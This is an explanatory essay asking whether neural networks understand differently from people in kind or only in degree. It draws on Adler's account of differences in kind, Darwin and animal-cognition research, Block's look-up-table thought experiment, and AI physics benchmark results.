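# Do neural networks understand differently from people in kind, or only in degree?

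## The question and the background it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The best-known networks today are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They routinely handle cases that were not among their examples, and researchers and philosophers disagree about whether they do so by understanding anything.

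A group of physicists once published a calculation for a black hole in a five-dimensional spacetime. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave several AI systems a four-dimensional version of the problem, whose answer had not been published as far as the researchers knew. Solving it requires finding or recalling the old calculation, rewriting its equations for four dimensions, and solving them numerically, with care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle. One of the original physicists needed about a day. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, got the right answer without hints. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong.

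Two things differ in degree if they share a property and one has more of it, and in kind if one has a property that the other lacks. People who see a difference in degree would say that GPT-6 Astra grasped the physics much as the physicist did, and that the weaker models grasped less of it. People who see a difference in kind would say that none of the three models grasped anything, and that more training of the same sort would improve their answers but never produce understanding.

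Both can find support in the rest of the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the suite's 50 problems. Graders first marked it wrong on several, but the experts who had set those problems then found mistakes in their own solutions, so the model can't simply have been reproducing their answers. However, it solved 46 without web access, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A sceptic can say that recall on that scale, plus a lot of practice at adapting formulas, explains the whole performance. But the two weaker models had the published formulas and failed to adapt them, and physicists memorise formulas too.

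### How a neural network learns

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*)

The *x*'s are the inputs and the *w*'s are the weights. What the network does depends on how its units connect and on the weights, which start out random. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, described the basic problem as how to decide whether to make a given connection stronger or weaker.

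The answer is to measure the error and work backwards from it. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist quoted in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?*, gives the example of a network that looks for tumours in medical images. Its training examples are hundreds of images with tumours and hundreds without, each with the correct answer attached. For each example, a formula known as the loss turns the network's error into a single number. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves that weight a small step in the helpful direction:

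new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *L* is the loss, *η* sets the size of the step, and the fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. After enough steps the network sorts the images well, though no one programmed in a description of what a tumour looks like.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a look-up table (a stored list of inputs with their answers) would have no loss on them and no answer for a new image. So researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training examples. The held-out examples usually come from the same source as the rest, which makes this a fairly gentle test. A harder test uses out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different source or range, such as images from another hospital's scanner.

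Language models apply this recipe to text. The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to give a probability to every possible next token in view of the ones before it:

*P*(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "To be or not to", after which a good model gives "be" a high probability. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If it gave "be" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If adjusting the weights raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a large model repeats this exercise trillions of times and may have trillions of adjustable numbers. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds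 it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

Most language models are transformers, a design in which each token's internal representation can draw on those of other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model connect "it" with "class". Nobody programs in that particular connection, or any word's meaning. As Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, points out, the models start with nothing like a dictionary and end up with a way of representing what words mean. (Whether "mean" is the right word there is part of the dispute.)

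This first stage, pretraining, yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. To improve this, developers train the model further on sample conversations and then reward it for good answers. People rank its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result. The most advanced models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each pass through the layers allows a limited amount of computation, but written steps carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, so the model can solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass.

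Millière and Buckner caution against treating a model's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer. They cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. They also warn against a mistake in the other direction, the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting them. Knowing how a system was trained isn't enough to know everything it learned. The sceptic's conclusion may still be true, but it doesn't follow from the training method alone.

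### What models can do at the end of 2026

Results on the 50 physics problems are fairly representative of what AI models can do now. The problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra worked through them at an average cost of under three dollars each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved 27. The models worked as agents, meaning they could search the literature and run their own code. Such agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, but they have made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The 50 problems called for known techniques. The physicists also report two impressions that they say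 they can't quantify: agents are poor at swapping an intractable problem for a related one that is easier and just as interesting, and when asked to invent problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull.

### Who holds which view

Hinton is the most prominent defender of continuity. He told a conference in 2024 that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models" (reported in Buntz 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). He bases part of his case on a tiny language model, described in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. It stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed sentences it had never seen, and he regards today's models as its descendants. He is not persuaded by the objection that models make up answers, and argued in October 2026 that people also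 reconstruct memories and confabulate (reported in ABC Color 2026, *Hinton, padre de la IA*). At the same event he predicted that AI will come to understand things that people never will, much as rats will never understand prime numbers. This seems to conflict with continuity, since it sounds like a difference in kind, with people as the ones who understand less. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also defend a position close to continuity, but through a theory of meaning. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations.

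Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for a difference in kind in 2020. They argued that a model trained only on text sees the form of language but not the link between words and the world, which more text can't supply. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe". Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues gave a different reason in *Large language models are not about language* (2025). In their view, human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought and develops from very little input, whereas the models analyse strings of words and need vast amounts of them. Training a model through cameras and a robot body would partly answer Bender and Koller's objection, but not that of Bolhuis, Moro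 and colleagues.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, think there may be several modes of understanding. They suggest that people rely on compact concepts that include causes and can be formed from few examples, while networks use statistical correlations on a scale no person could hold in mind. This might also count as understanding, of a nonhuman sort, and each sort would suit different problems. On this view, a network could still understand things even if it had no human understanding at all.

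In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, including 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. Overall agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from other sources, such as images or sensor data. These results come from the 327 respondents who had published recently in the field's main venues. The total of 480 that Mitchell and Krakauer give is everyone who finished the questionnaire. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

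A newer survey offers weak evidence that opinion has moved towards crediting models with understanding. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something current systems lack, which the organisers read as a change since 2022. But the earlier question was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the later one was about existing systems. Leaving a box unticked also isn't the same as saying that the ability is there, since 47% left "embodiment" unticked even though chatbots have no bodies. About 71% of the same researchers declined to call current systems intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems built on similar technology would be. They were judging models nearly two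 years older than those that solved the physics problems.

### Why the answer matters

The answer affects where researchers should put their effort. If the difference is one of degree, larger networks and more or better training should keep narrowing it. If it is one of kind, those methods will stop bringing networks closer to human understanding, and further progress will need something new. In the 2022 survey, only 17% of respondents thought that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in language processing, though they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought so. The years since haven't tested that view cleanly, because developers also added rewards for correct answers, written-out reasoning and tools. People who believe the difference is one of kind can argue that these additions achieved what more text could not, while those who disagree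 can reply that the network still learns by small adjustments to its weights.

The other stake is trust. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that people often discover the limits of AI systems only after a serious failure in use, for instance in healthcare or legal decisions. Test scores are supposed to reveal those limits earlier, but they don't always. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gave an argument, such as one for letting felons vote, and two opposed statements, and BERT had to pick the statement that fitted the argument. Researchers then noticed that words like "not" in the statements helped give away the answer. When they changed the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

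Better tests may not solve this problem. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for very large models any test may contain correlations, too complex for people to notice, that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. But, as they acknowledge, it is unclear why anyone should still call these correlations shortcuts if they produced everything that understanding produces.

Chen and colleagues use an invented example to show why an undisputed score may not settle how much a program understands. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The second, EQUATION, computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance will say that LOOK-UP understands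 more. Someone who thinks that performance is only evidence of what goes on inside will prefer EQUATION, which captures how distance depends on time and gives an answer even for times that nobody recorded. The physics results leave room for the same disagreement, because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. A physicist who sees 49 right answers out of 50 can reasonably expect the model to get the next calculation of this sort right, but how much she can expect on a problem unlike any of the 50 depends on how the model solved them.

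## What a difference in kind is

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed his account of degree and kind for an older dispute about people and animals. In his 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, he asked how human beings differ from everything else on earth. He eventually turned to machines because he thought that only a machine could settle the question.

### Three ways to differ

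Adler's *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of a later chapter, gives the simplest examples. (Adler died in 2001, so several of his pieces are cited by their reprint dates.) Two runways differ in degree if one is longer than the other. A triangle and a circle differ in kind because the triangle has angles and the circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more only makes us more certain. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree in other respects, so a long list of shared traits doesn't rule out a difference in kind.

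Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put these ideas into logical form in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). With her notation slightly simplified, the definitions are:

- *x* and *y* differ in degree in *P* if *P* comes in amounts, both have it, and *x* has more.
- *x* and *y* differ in kind in *Q* if *Q* does not come in amounts, *x* has it, and *y* lacks it.
- That difference in kind is superficial if there is a graded property *P* with a threshold *t*, such that *P*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *P*(*y*) < *t*, and this explains why *x* has *Q* and *y* doesn't.
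- It is radical if no threshold of this sort explains it.

Explaining something here means giving a sufficient condition for it. A difference can therefore be radical even if a property that varies by degree is necessary for it. Adler accepted that nobody thinks without a brain and that brains differ in degree, but he doubted that having a brain was sufficient for thought.

Water just above its freezing point flows and ice just below it doesn't, which is a difference in kind. The difference is superficial, because the molecules are the same in both and differ only in how they move, and a threshold in that motion explains why only the water flows.

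Seven is odd and eight is even, and no whole number is slightly odd. A threshold in size can't explain this difference, because odd and even numbers alternate all the way up, so the difference is radical if we take the definition literally.

Vertebrates differ in kind from invertebrates because they have backbones and invertebrates have none, but the two may not differ radically. Adler declined to give any example of a radical difference among lifeless things or among organisms other than people, because he was fairly confident that someone could find an underlying difference in degree. If the human mind did differ radically from animal minds, that would be the only break in the continuity of nature, and he admitted that this might be disturbing. Anyone who says that networks differ radically from people also has the problem that the clear examples of radical difference come from mathematics.

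### Economos's objections

Economos noticed that the definition counts far too many differences as radical. Every physical object has a location in space and time that no other object has. An object either has that location or lacks it, and no threshold explains which. So by this definition, any two objects differ radically in kind. Even two copies of a language model with identical weights would differ radically if they ran on neighbouring computers.

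She thought that restricting which properties count could probably avoid this. For understanding, the restriction would have to exclude location and keep whatever bears on grasping how things are connected. This is hard because people disagree about which properties do. Someone who thinks that only living things understand will want to include being alive, while someone who thinks that only the pattern of computation matters will want to exclude it. They can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it differs from a person in a way that counts.

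Whether two things differ in kind may also depend on how we describe them. A glass of water seems radically different from a single molecule because it has a temperature and the molecule has none, but as Economos points out, the concept of temperature isn't defined for a single molecule. She wondered whether differences in kind depend in this way on the model one uses, and said she couldn't resolve the question within Adler's framework. Likewise, understanding doesn't appear in a description of a network as multiplication and addition, or in a description of a brain as nerve cells passing signals. Comparing a network described as arithmetic with a person described as having thoughts will produce a difference in kind whatever the facts are.

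She also warned that the concept is weaker than it sounds, because a difference in kind doesn't have to be a necessary one. Eight could not have been odd, but a man with one arm, who differs in kind from a man with two, could have had two. So the fact that *y* lacks a property now doesn't mean that *y* could never have it.

### The earlier dispute, about animals

Charles Darwin gave the classic statement of continuity in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals was immense but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". His evidence was that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason appear in other animals, at least in an early form. He added that if some powers, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, were peculiar to people, they might be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which themselves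 came mainly from the long use of language. In Adler's terms, this would be a superficial difference in kind, so Darwin would have to give up "not of kind" but could keep the continuity of nature.

Adler replied to Darwin's successors in *The Confusion of the Animalists* (2005), an essay from the 1970s, when several chimpanzees had learned to use signs. He argued that we should credit a creature with an unobservable power only if we can't explain its behaviour otherwise. Everything that animals do, he thought, can be explained by perceptual thought, the ability to treat similar things alike when one perceives them or, to a slight degree, remembers them. But perceptual thought can't explain human language, which has words for things that nobody can perceive, such as justice and infinity. He concluded that people also have conceptual thought, which animals lack.

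Animals that have learned to find food on square mats will also go to squares of other sizes and colours, which takes only perceptual thought. But a child who has never seen a kindergarten can learn the word "kindergarten" by being told that it is a place where children go to play. According to Adler, no chimpanzee had learned a name from a description, used a sign for something imperceptible, or mastered words like "if" and "not". He accepted that another twenty or hundred years of research might prove him wrong.

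The weak point is the premise that perceptual thought explains everything animals do, because by the 2000s animals were passing tests that seemed to require a grasp of abstract relations. In one of these, the animal sees a pair of objects and has to choose another pair related in the same way. If the two objects are identical (AA), the right choice is BB, not CD. If they differ (EF), it is GH, not JJ. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays of objects.

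Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness. It only has to estimate how varied each display is and pick the display with similar variety. A standard measure of variety is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the display that icons of type *i* take up. The entropy is 0 for sixteen identical icons, 4 for sixteen different ones, and 1 for two different ones. An animal that relies on variety should therefore struggle when a "different" display shrinks from sixteen icons to two. It should have no trouble with a "same" display, which has an entropy of 0 at either size.

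Joël Fagot and colleagues ran this experiment in 2001 with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with sixteen icons in the sample and could then do it with new icons. When the sample shrank to two icons, the people did about as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials while keeping their earlier score on "same" trials. The experiment had only four subjects, but the variety explanation predicts this lopsided result, and it is hard to see why a baboon with a general concept of difference would produce it.

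From this and many other cases, Penn and colleagues concluded that Darwin was mistaken. Many animals can learn relations between things they perceive, but only people can reinterpret those relations in terms of higher-order ones, as when a child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Their wording suggests both a difference in kind and a difference in degree. They write that only people have the necessary processes, which is a claim about kind, but they also describe a discontinuity "in the degree" to which human and animal minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules. They accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, so they can't have meant anything like Adler's immaterial mind.

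Most of the published commentaries opposed them, according to MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), and several pointed to flexible relational abilities in dolphins and birds. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), one of the commentaries, attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of all our closest relatives and calls it premature to trace everything to a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and suggests that animals that had those experiences might get further. If so, the experiments show what animals lack after the upbringing they had, but not what they could never acquire. Similarly, a network that fails a test after one course of training might pass it after another.

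### The machine that would refute Adler

Adler thought that no animal could settle whether the human difference was superficial or radical. If dolphins learned to hold a conversation, they would have conceptual thought, but one could still say that they had it through something immaterial, as people might. In *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004), a chapter of the 1967 book, Adler argued that nobody could seriously say this of a machine, because people would have assembled it step by step from material parts.

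Adler took the test from René Descartes, who had denied that any machine could converse as people do, and from the mathematician Alan Turing. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden and both free to lie, and tries to tell which is which. *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), a lecture Adler gave in August 1967, counts the machine as successful if the interrogator can only guess. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, and an interrogator would need to be right 85% or 90% of the time to show more than guesswork. Adler expected an answer within 50 to 150 years, and ChatGPT came out 55 years later.

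He ruled out machines that only follow a program written for them. The machine had to start with "infant programming" (a few built-in connections) and learn English from there. It also had to be able to make mistakes that didn't come from a broken part. How it worked was irrelevant, because a machine could think conceptually without working like a brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

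Language models fit most of this description, since they learn English from examples and make plenty of mistakes even when nothing is broken. They converse in ordinary English about almost anything, including justice and infinity, and can use a new word after someone describes what it means. Adler's stricter standard is a slightly odd measure of this, because a model as good at physics as GPT-6 Astra would have to hide that skill to pass as a person. His looser standard requires only a machine that uses a language such as English as people use it, and today's models meet it or come very close.

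Adler said that if engineers succeeded, it would follow that matter can think, that people differ only superficially from other animals, and that his own argument for the opposite contains a mistake. He believed that success would also rule out free will and undermine central Christian doctrines. Repeated failure would make his view more probable but never prove it, he explained in *Man and machine, part 2*, because engineers could always blame the technology. In 1993 he still held that the difference was radical, but he told an audience of AI researchers that he might be wrong, according to *Presentation on Intelligence* (2014).

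The argument he would have had to re-examine is that concepts are universal, since the concept of a triangle covers every triangle, while everything material is particular. Concepts are therefore not material. Economos had already objected to this in 1968. A spoken word is a particular sound, though the word itself is general and anyone can say it. In the same way, a person can think of triangles in general by means of a particular brain state. If she is right, the argument doesn't rule out a particular state of a network doing the same.

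A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that language models have concepts, arguing that statistical patterns in text explain their conversation, so Adler's own rule forbids crediting them with a further power. But Adler inferred that people have concepts from their conversation. If a system without concepts can converse, that inference fails for people too. He couldn't appeal to introspection instead, because he held that people infer their concepts rather than observe them.

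The sceptic's best answer is that the models learned from text that people wrote, so the concepts that explain the conversation may all have been in the writers. This is reasonable, but a sceptic who says it abandons Adler's test, because the verdict then depends on how the machine came to converse and on what goes on inside it. Conversing machines are strong evidence that conversation needs nothing immaterial. Whether they have concepts in Adler's sense depends on what networks represent, which a later section on abstraction discusses.

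### Two inferences that fail

In the 1966 lecture *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler said that intermediates are always possible between things that differ in degree but impossible between things that differ in kind, since a thing either has a property or lacks it. Someone could argue from these definitions that if there are intermediate cases, the difference can only be one of degree.

Two systems can differ in kind even if a series of small changes connects them. The opposing argument, applied to networks, starts from a series of systems running from a look-up table to a physicist, each only slightly different from its neighbour. It assumes that so slight a change can never make the difference between understanding and not understanding, and concludes that understanding begins nowhere in the series, so the ends do not differ in kind. But the same reasoning would show that nobody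 is bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Many ordinary properties have vague boundaries, which make some cases hard to classify but leave the clear cases at either end as different as they were.

Even where the boundary is sharp, a series of intermediate cases can also be intermediate in the wrong respect. Ice passes through every intermediate temperature as it warms, but it doesn't pass through intermediate degrees of flowing. Likewise, a series of ever larger networks is intermediate in size. To show that understanding itself comes in degrees, we would need cases that are intermediate in understanding, and a middling test score may not be one. A model that gets half the answers right might half understand every problem, or fully understand half of them and the rest not at all. (The next section considers what partial understanding could be.) Darwin asked at what age a newborn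 infant comes to possess the power of abstraction. There may be no exact answer, but it doesn't follow that newborns have a little of it. A gradual path from one state to the other is better evidence that the difference is not radical than that it is only one of degree.

A large gap does not by itself show a difference in kind. Darwin compared ants with the female scale insect, which attaches herself to a plant, sucks its sap, never moves again and lays eggs. Ants build, store food, keep aphids for their honeydew and recognise one another after months apart. He thought ants and scale insects differed more in mental power than people and the highest mammals do, yet no one had put the two insects in separate classes. Other insects fill the gap between them, but no animals fill the gap between people and apes, which he put down to extinction.

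Adler agreed with the general point and called such cases merely apparent differences in kind. If you black out bands of a rainbow, the remaining colours seem to fall into separate kinds, but only because the shades between them are missing. The gap between children and language models in how much language they learn from may also be a merely apparent difference in kind. It is enormous, but an amount of text is a matter of degree. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues emphasize this gap, but to establish a difference in kind they need their further claim that the human mind has a system the models lack. A small gap can also be a difference in kind, as it is between seven and eight.

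### Four claims about networks

The claim that neural networks understand differently in kind from people can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

They may mean that people have something networks lack altogether, such as concepts of things that can't be perceived. This is Adler's basic definition, and it describes networks as they are now. A single network with the property would refute the claim that all networks lack it. Even if today's networks all lack it, next year's may not, because lacking a property doesn't mean being unable to have it.

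Or they may mean that networks have not crossed a threshold. On this view, understanding depends on having enough of something that networks already have in part, and the difference is superficial. Many people who believe in continuity could accept this, because it implies that networks will understand if they gain enough of that thing. It also implies that understanding might appear suddenly, and the section on evidence covers whether abilities do appear suddenly as networks grow.

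A claim that the mechanism differs is easier to establish but proves less. Networks learn differently from children and run on different hardware. But a bird and an aeroplane both fly, using different mechanisms. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there are several modes of understanding, which would allow for a network that understands by its own means. The mechanism matters to the dispute when it affects what the system can do in new cases. A table of past observations, for example, can't answer a question about a time it has no entry for.

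The strongest claim is that more training of the same sort could never be enough. Browning and LeCun made this claim about training on language alone. It doesn't follow from any of the other three claims, and it doesn't require a radical difference. The difference between ice and water is superficial, but a larger ice cube at the same temperature is no closer to melting, because melting depends on temperature and not on size. Understanding might likewise depend on a threshold in something that more text doesn't increase. Anyone who makes the claim has to say whether "the same sort" means more text, more data of any kind, or any training that adjusts weights. If a network came to understand things after training through cameras and a robot body, the claim about adjusting weights would be false, but Browning and LeCun's claim about language would still stand.

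## What understanding is, and whether it comes in degrees

You can know that it is raining by looking out the window, even if you don't know what causes rain. To understand the weather, you have to grasp how temperature, moisture and wind affect one another. Philosophers commonly start from this contrast between knowing and understanding, and say that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected.

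The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change to one part will affect the others. The philosopher James Woodward treats "seeing" such connections as the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Someone who has only been told the right explanation may be unable to answer them. The philosopher Alison Hills points out that a person can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. If she understood the connection, she could work out whether she would still have to give in a world where nobody was needy.

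A related idea is that understanding compresses many facts into a few. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reserve the term "principled understanding" for a grasp of the compact rule that unifies a range of facts, as opposed to a memory of each. For example, one can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and much else, from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. Understanding requires more than compression, though. A zip file of astronomical measurements is smaller than the original, but it doesn't help anyone work out what would happen if a planet were heavier.

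### Knowing, feeling and performing

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) argues that it is, and reports that philosophers of science generally agree while nearly all the major epistemologists who have considered the matter deny it. Part of the disagreement is about luck. Suppose you read a history of the Comanche that is full of mistakes, but your dyslexia happens to turn every mistake into a truth. You hardly know these things, since you came to believe them by a fluke. Jonathan Kvanvig, who invented the example, thinks you could still understand the subject, because you see how the facts fit together. Others think nobody can come to understand the world by that sort of accident. If they are right, whether a network understands may depend on how its internal states came about as well as on what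 they are.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. So even if networks never have this feeling, it doesn't follow that they understand nothing.

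Performance can mislead as well. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to beat one of them or draw with both, even if he doesn't understand chess.

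### What LOOK-UP and EQUATION understand

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into two families. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind can also require that the model or ability come from suitable contact with the thing understood, or add a requirement about conscious experience.

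Chen and colleagues also ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to specify the system and the target. GPT-6 Astra alone is a different system from GPT-6 Astra with literature search and code execution, and the second system solved the physics problems. The target matters because a system could understand falling bodies without understanding grief.

These accounts lead to different conclusions about the two programs from the opening section, LOOK-UP (a table, 83% right) and EQUATION (*d* = ½*gt*², 76% right). With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, EQUATION predicts a fall of 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two.

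On a model-based account, EQUATION understands more, because it represents how distance depends on time. If the time doubles, the distance quadruples:

½*g*(2*t*)² = 4 × ½*gt*²

LOOK-UP may contain both 4.9 and 19.6, but nothing in it connects them. Where air resistance is negligible and the times are all in the table, the two programs give the same answers, yet EQUATION still has the better claim to understanding. The difficulty for this account is specifying which internal properties matter and detecting them reliably. Those properties must also guide behavior. If a scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she constantly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say that she understood it.

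On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which performance counts. If the test score counts, LOOK-UP is ahead by seven percentage points, but that score depends heavily on the questions. LOOK-UP would get nothing right if the examiner asked only about times missing from the table, and EQUATION would get everything right if all the objects fell in a vacuum. Researchers usually care about generalisation, which favours EQUATION, but they still have to decide how much it understands. It predicts the fall of a steel ball well and the fall of a feather badly, so perhaps it understands only how things fall without air. A finite set of test results never quite settles which general ability a system has, which is one reason to look inside it.

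EQUATION has more trouble with Woodward's questions. Someone who understands the formula can say how far a ball would fall on the Moon by using a smaller *g*. EQUATION accepts only a time, so it can't calculate this unless a programmer changes it. It captures one dependence, which is more than LOOK-UP does, but its understanding is shallow at best. Chen and colleagues explain that "deep" can mean different things. On a model-based account, a deeper model contains more basic principles, as Newton's does compared with Kepler's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better or broader performance.

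If understanding depends on a program's history, the comparison is more complicated. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it to real objects falling through air. That might justify saying that it understands those falls, but hardly that it understands gravity. The example leaves EQUATION's origin unspecified, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about the two programs because they imagine different histories for them. If understanding requires experience, that doesn't distinguish the programs, since presumably neither feels anything.

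### Block's conversation machine

Block, a philosopher, also imagined a look-up table big enough to hold a conversation. He was writing in 1981 about intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the sentence after that. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator types and can therefore pass an hour-long Turing test.

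Most people agree. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation, so the machine is only repeating someone else, as Jones does at chess. Block added that the machine lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, though he admitted that he couldn't say what this richness is. But he didn't require the processing to be human. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information quite differently.

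An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block arbitrarily assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. If something could converse perfectly without intelligence, then intelligence can't simply be the capacity to converse.

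A defender of the ability-based account could respond that the capacity counts as understanding only if it doesn't depend on storing such a huge number of cases. This amendment is sensible and fits the idea that understanding involves compression. But Block pointed out that it restricts what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has given up the claim that only behaviour matters.

Language models are not machines of this sort. A model with a few trillion weights has on the order of 10¹² numbers to work with, and can't store anything like 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It has to produce most of its replies from something much more compact, though that could still be a huge collection of heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that work without capturing why. Beckmann and Queloz think that models contain a mixture of memorised passages, shallow statistics and mechanisms that deserve to be called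 understanding. Block's point about the pun is also hard to apply to language models, because he accepted that if engineers built a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. By that standard, a model that solves a problem whose answer nobody had written down is not just an echo, as it would be if it recited a joke.

### The argument from gradability

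People understand some things better than others, which suggests a quick argument for continuity:

- Understanding comes in degrees.
- If a property comes in degrees, things can differ in it only in degree.
- So people and networks differ in understanding only in degree.

Baumberger (2019) observes in *Explicating Objectual Understanding* that hardly anyone disputes that understanding comes in degrees. But something can lack a graded property altogether. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, the linguists Kennedy and McNally discuss adjectives such as "awake", "open" and "bent". A baby can be more awake than it was a few minutes ago, but a baby that is fast asleep isn't awake even to a low degree.

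"Tall" behaves differently, since even the shortest person has some height. One of Kennedy and McNally's tests for the difference is whether "half" makes sense with the word. A glass can be half full, but a rope can't be half long, because "half" needs a scale with both a bottom and a top. They apply the test to adjectives, but "understand" seems to pass it too, since people say they half understood a lecture. This suggests that we ordinarily think of understanding as something one can lack entirely, though it is evidence about English and not about networks. Two things differ in degree only if both have the property, so the argument takes for granted that networks have some understanding, which the sceptic disputes.

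A system either has some understanding or has none, so this can be a difference in kind in Adler's sense. But it is only a superficial difference in kind if it is explained by a threshold in something else, such as the variety of the training examples.

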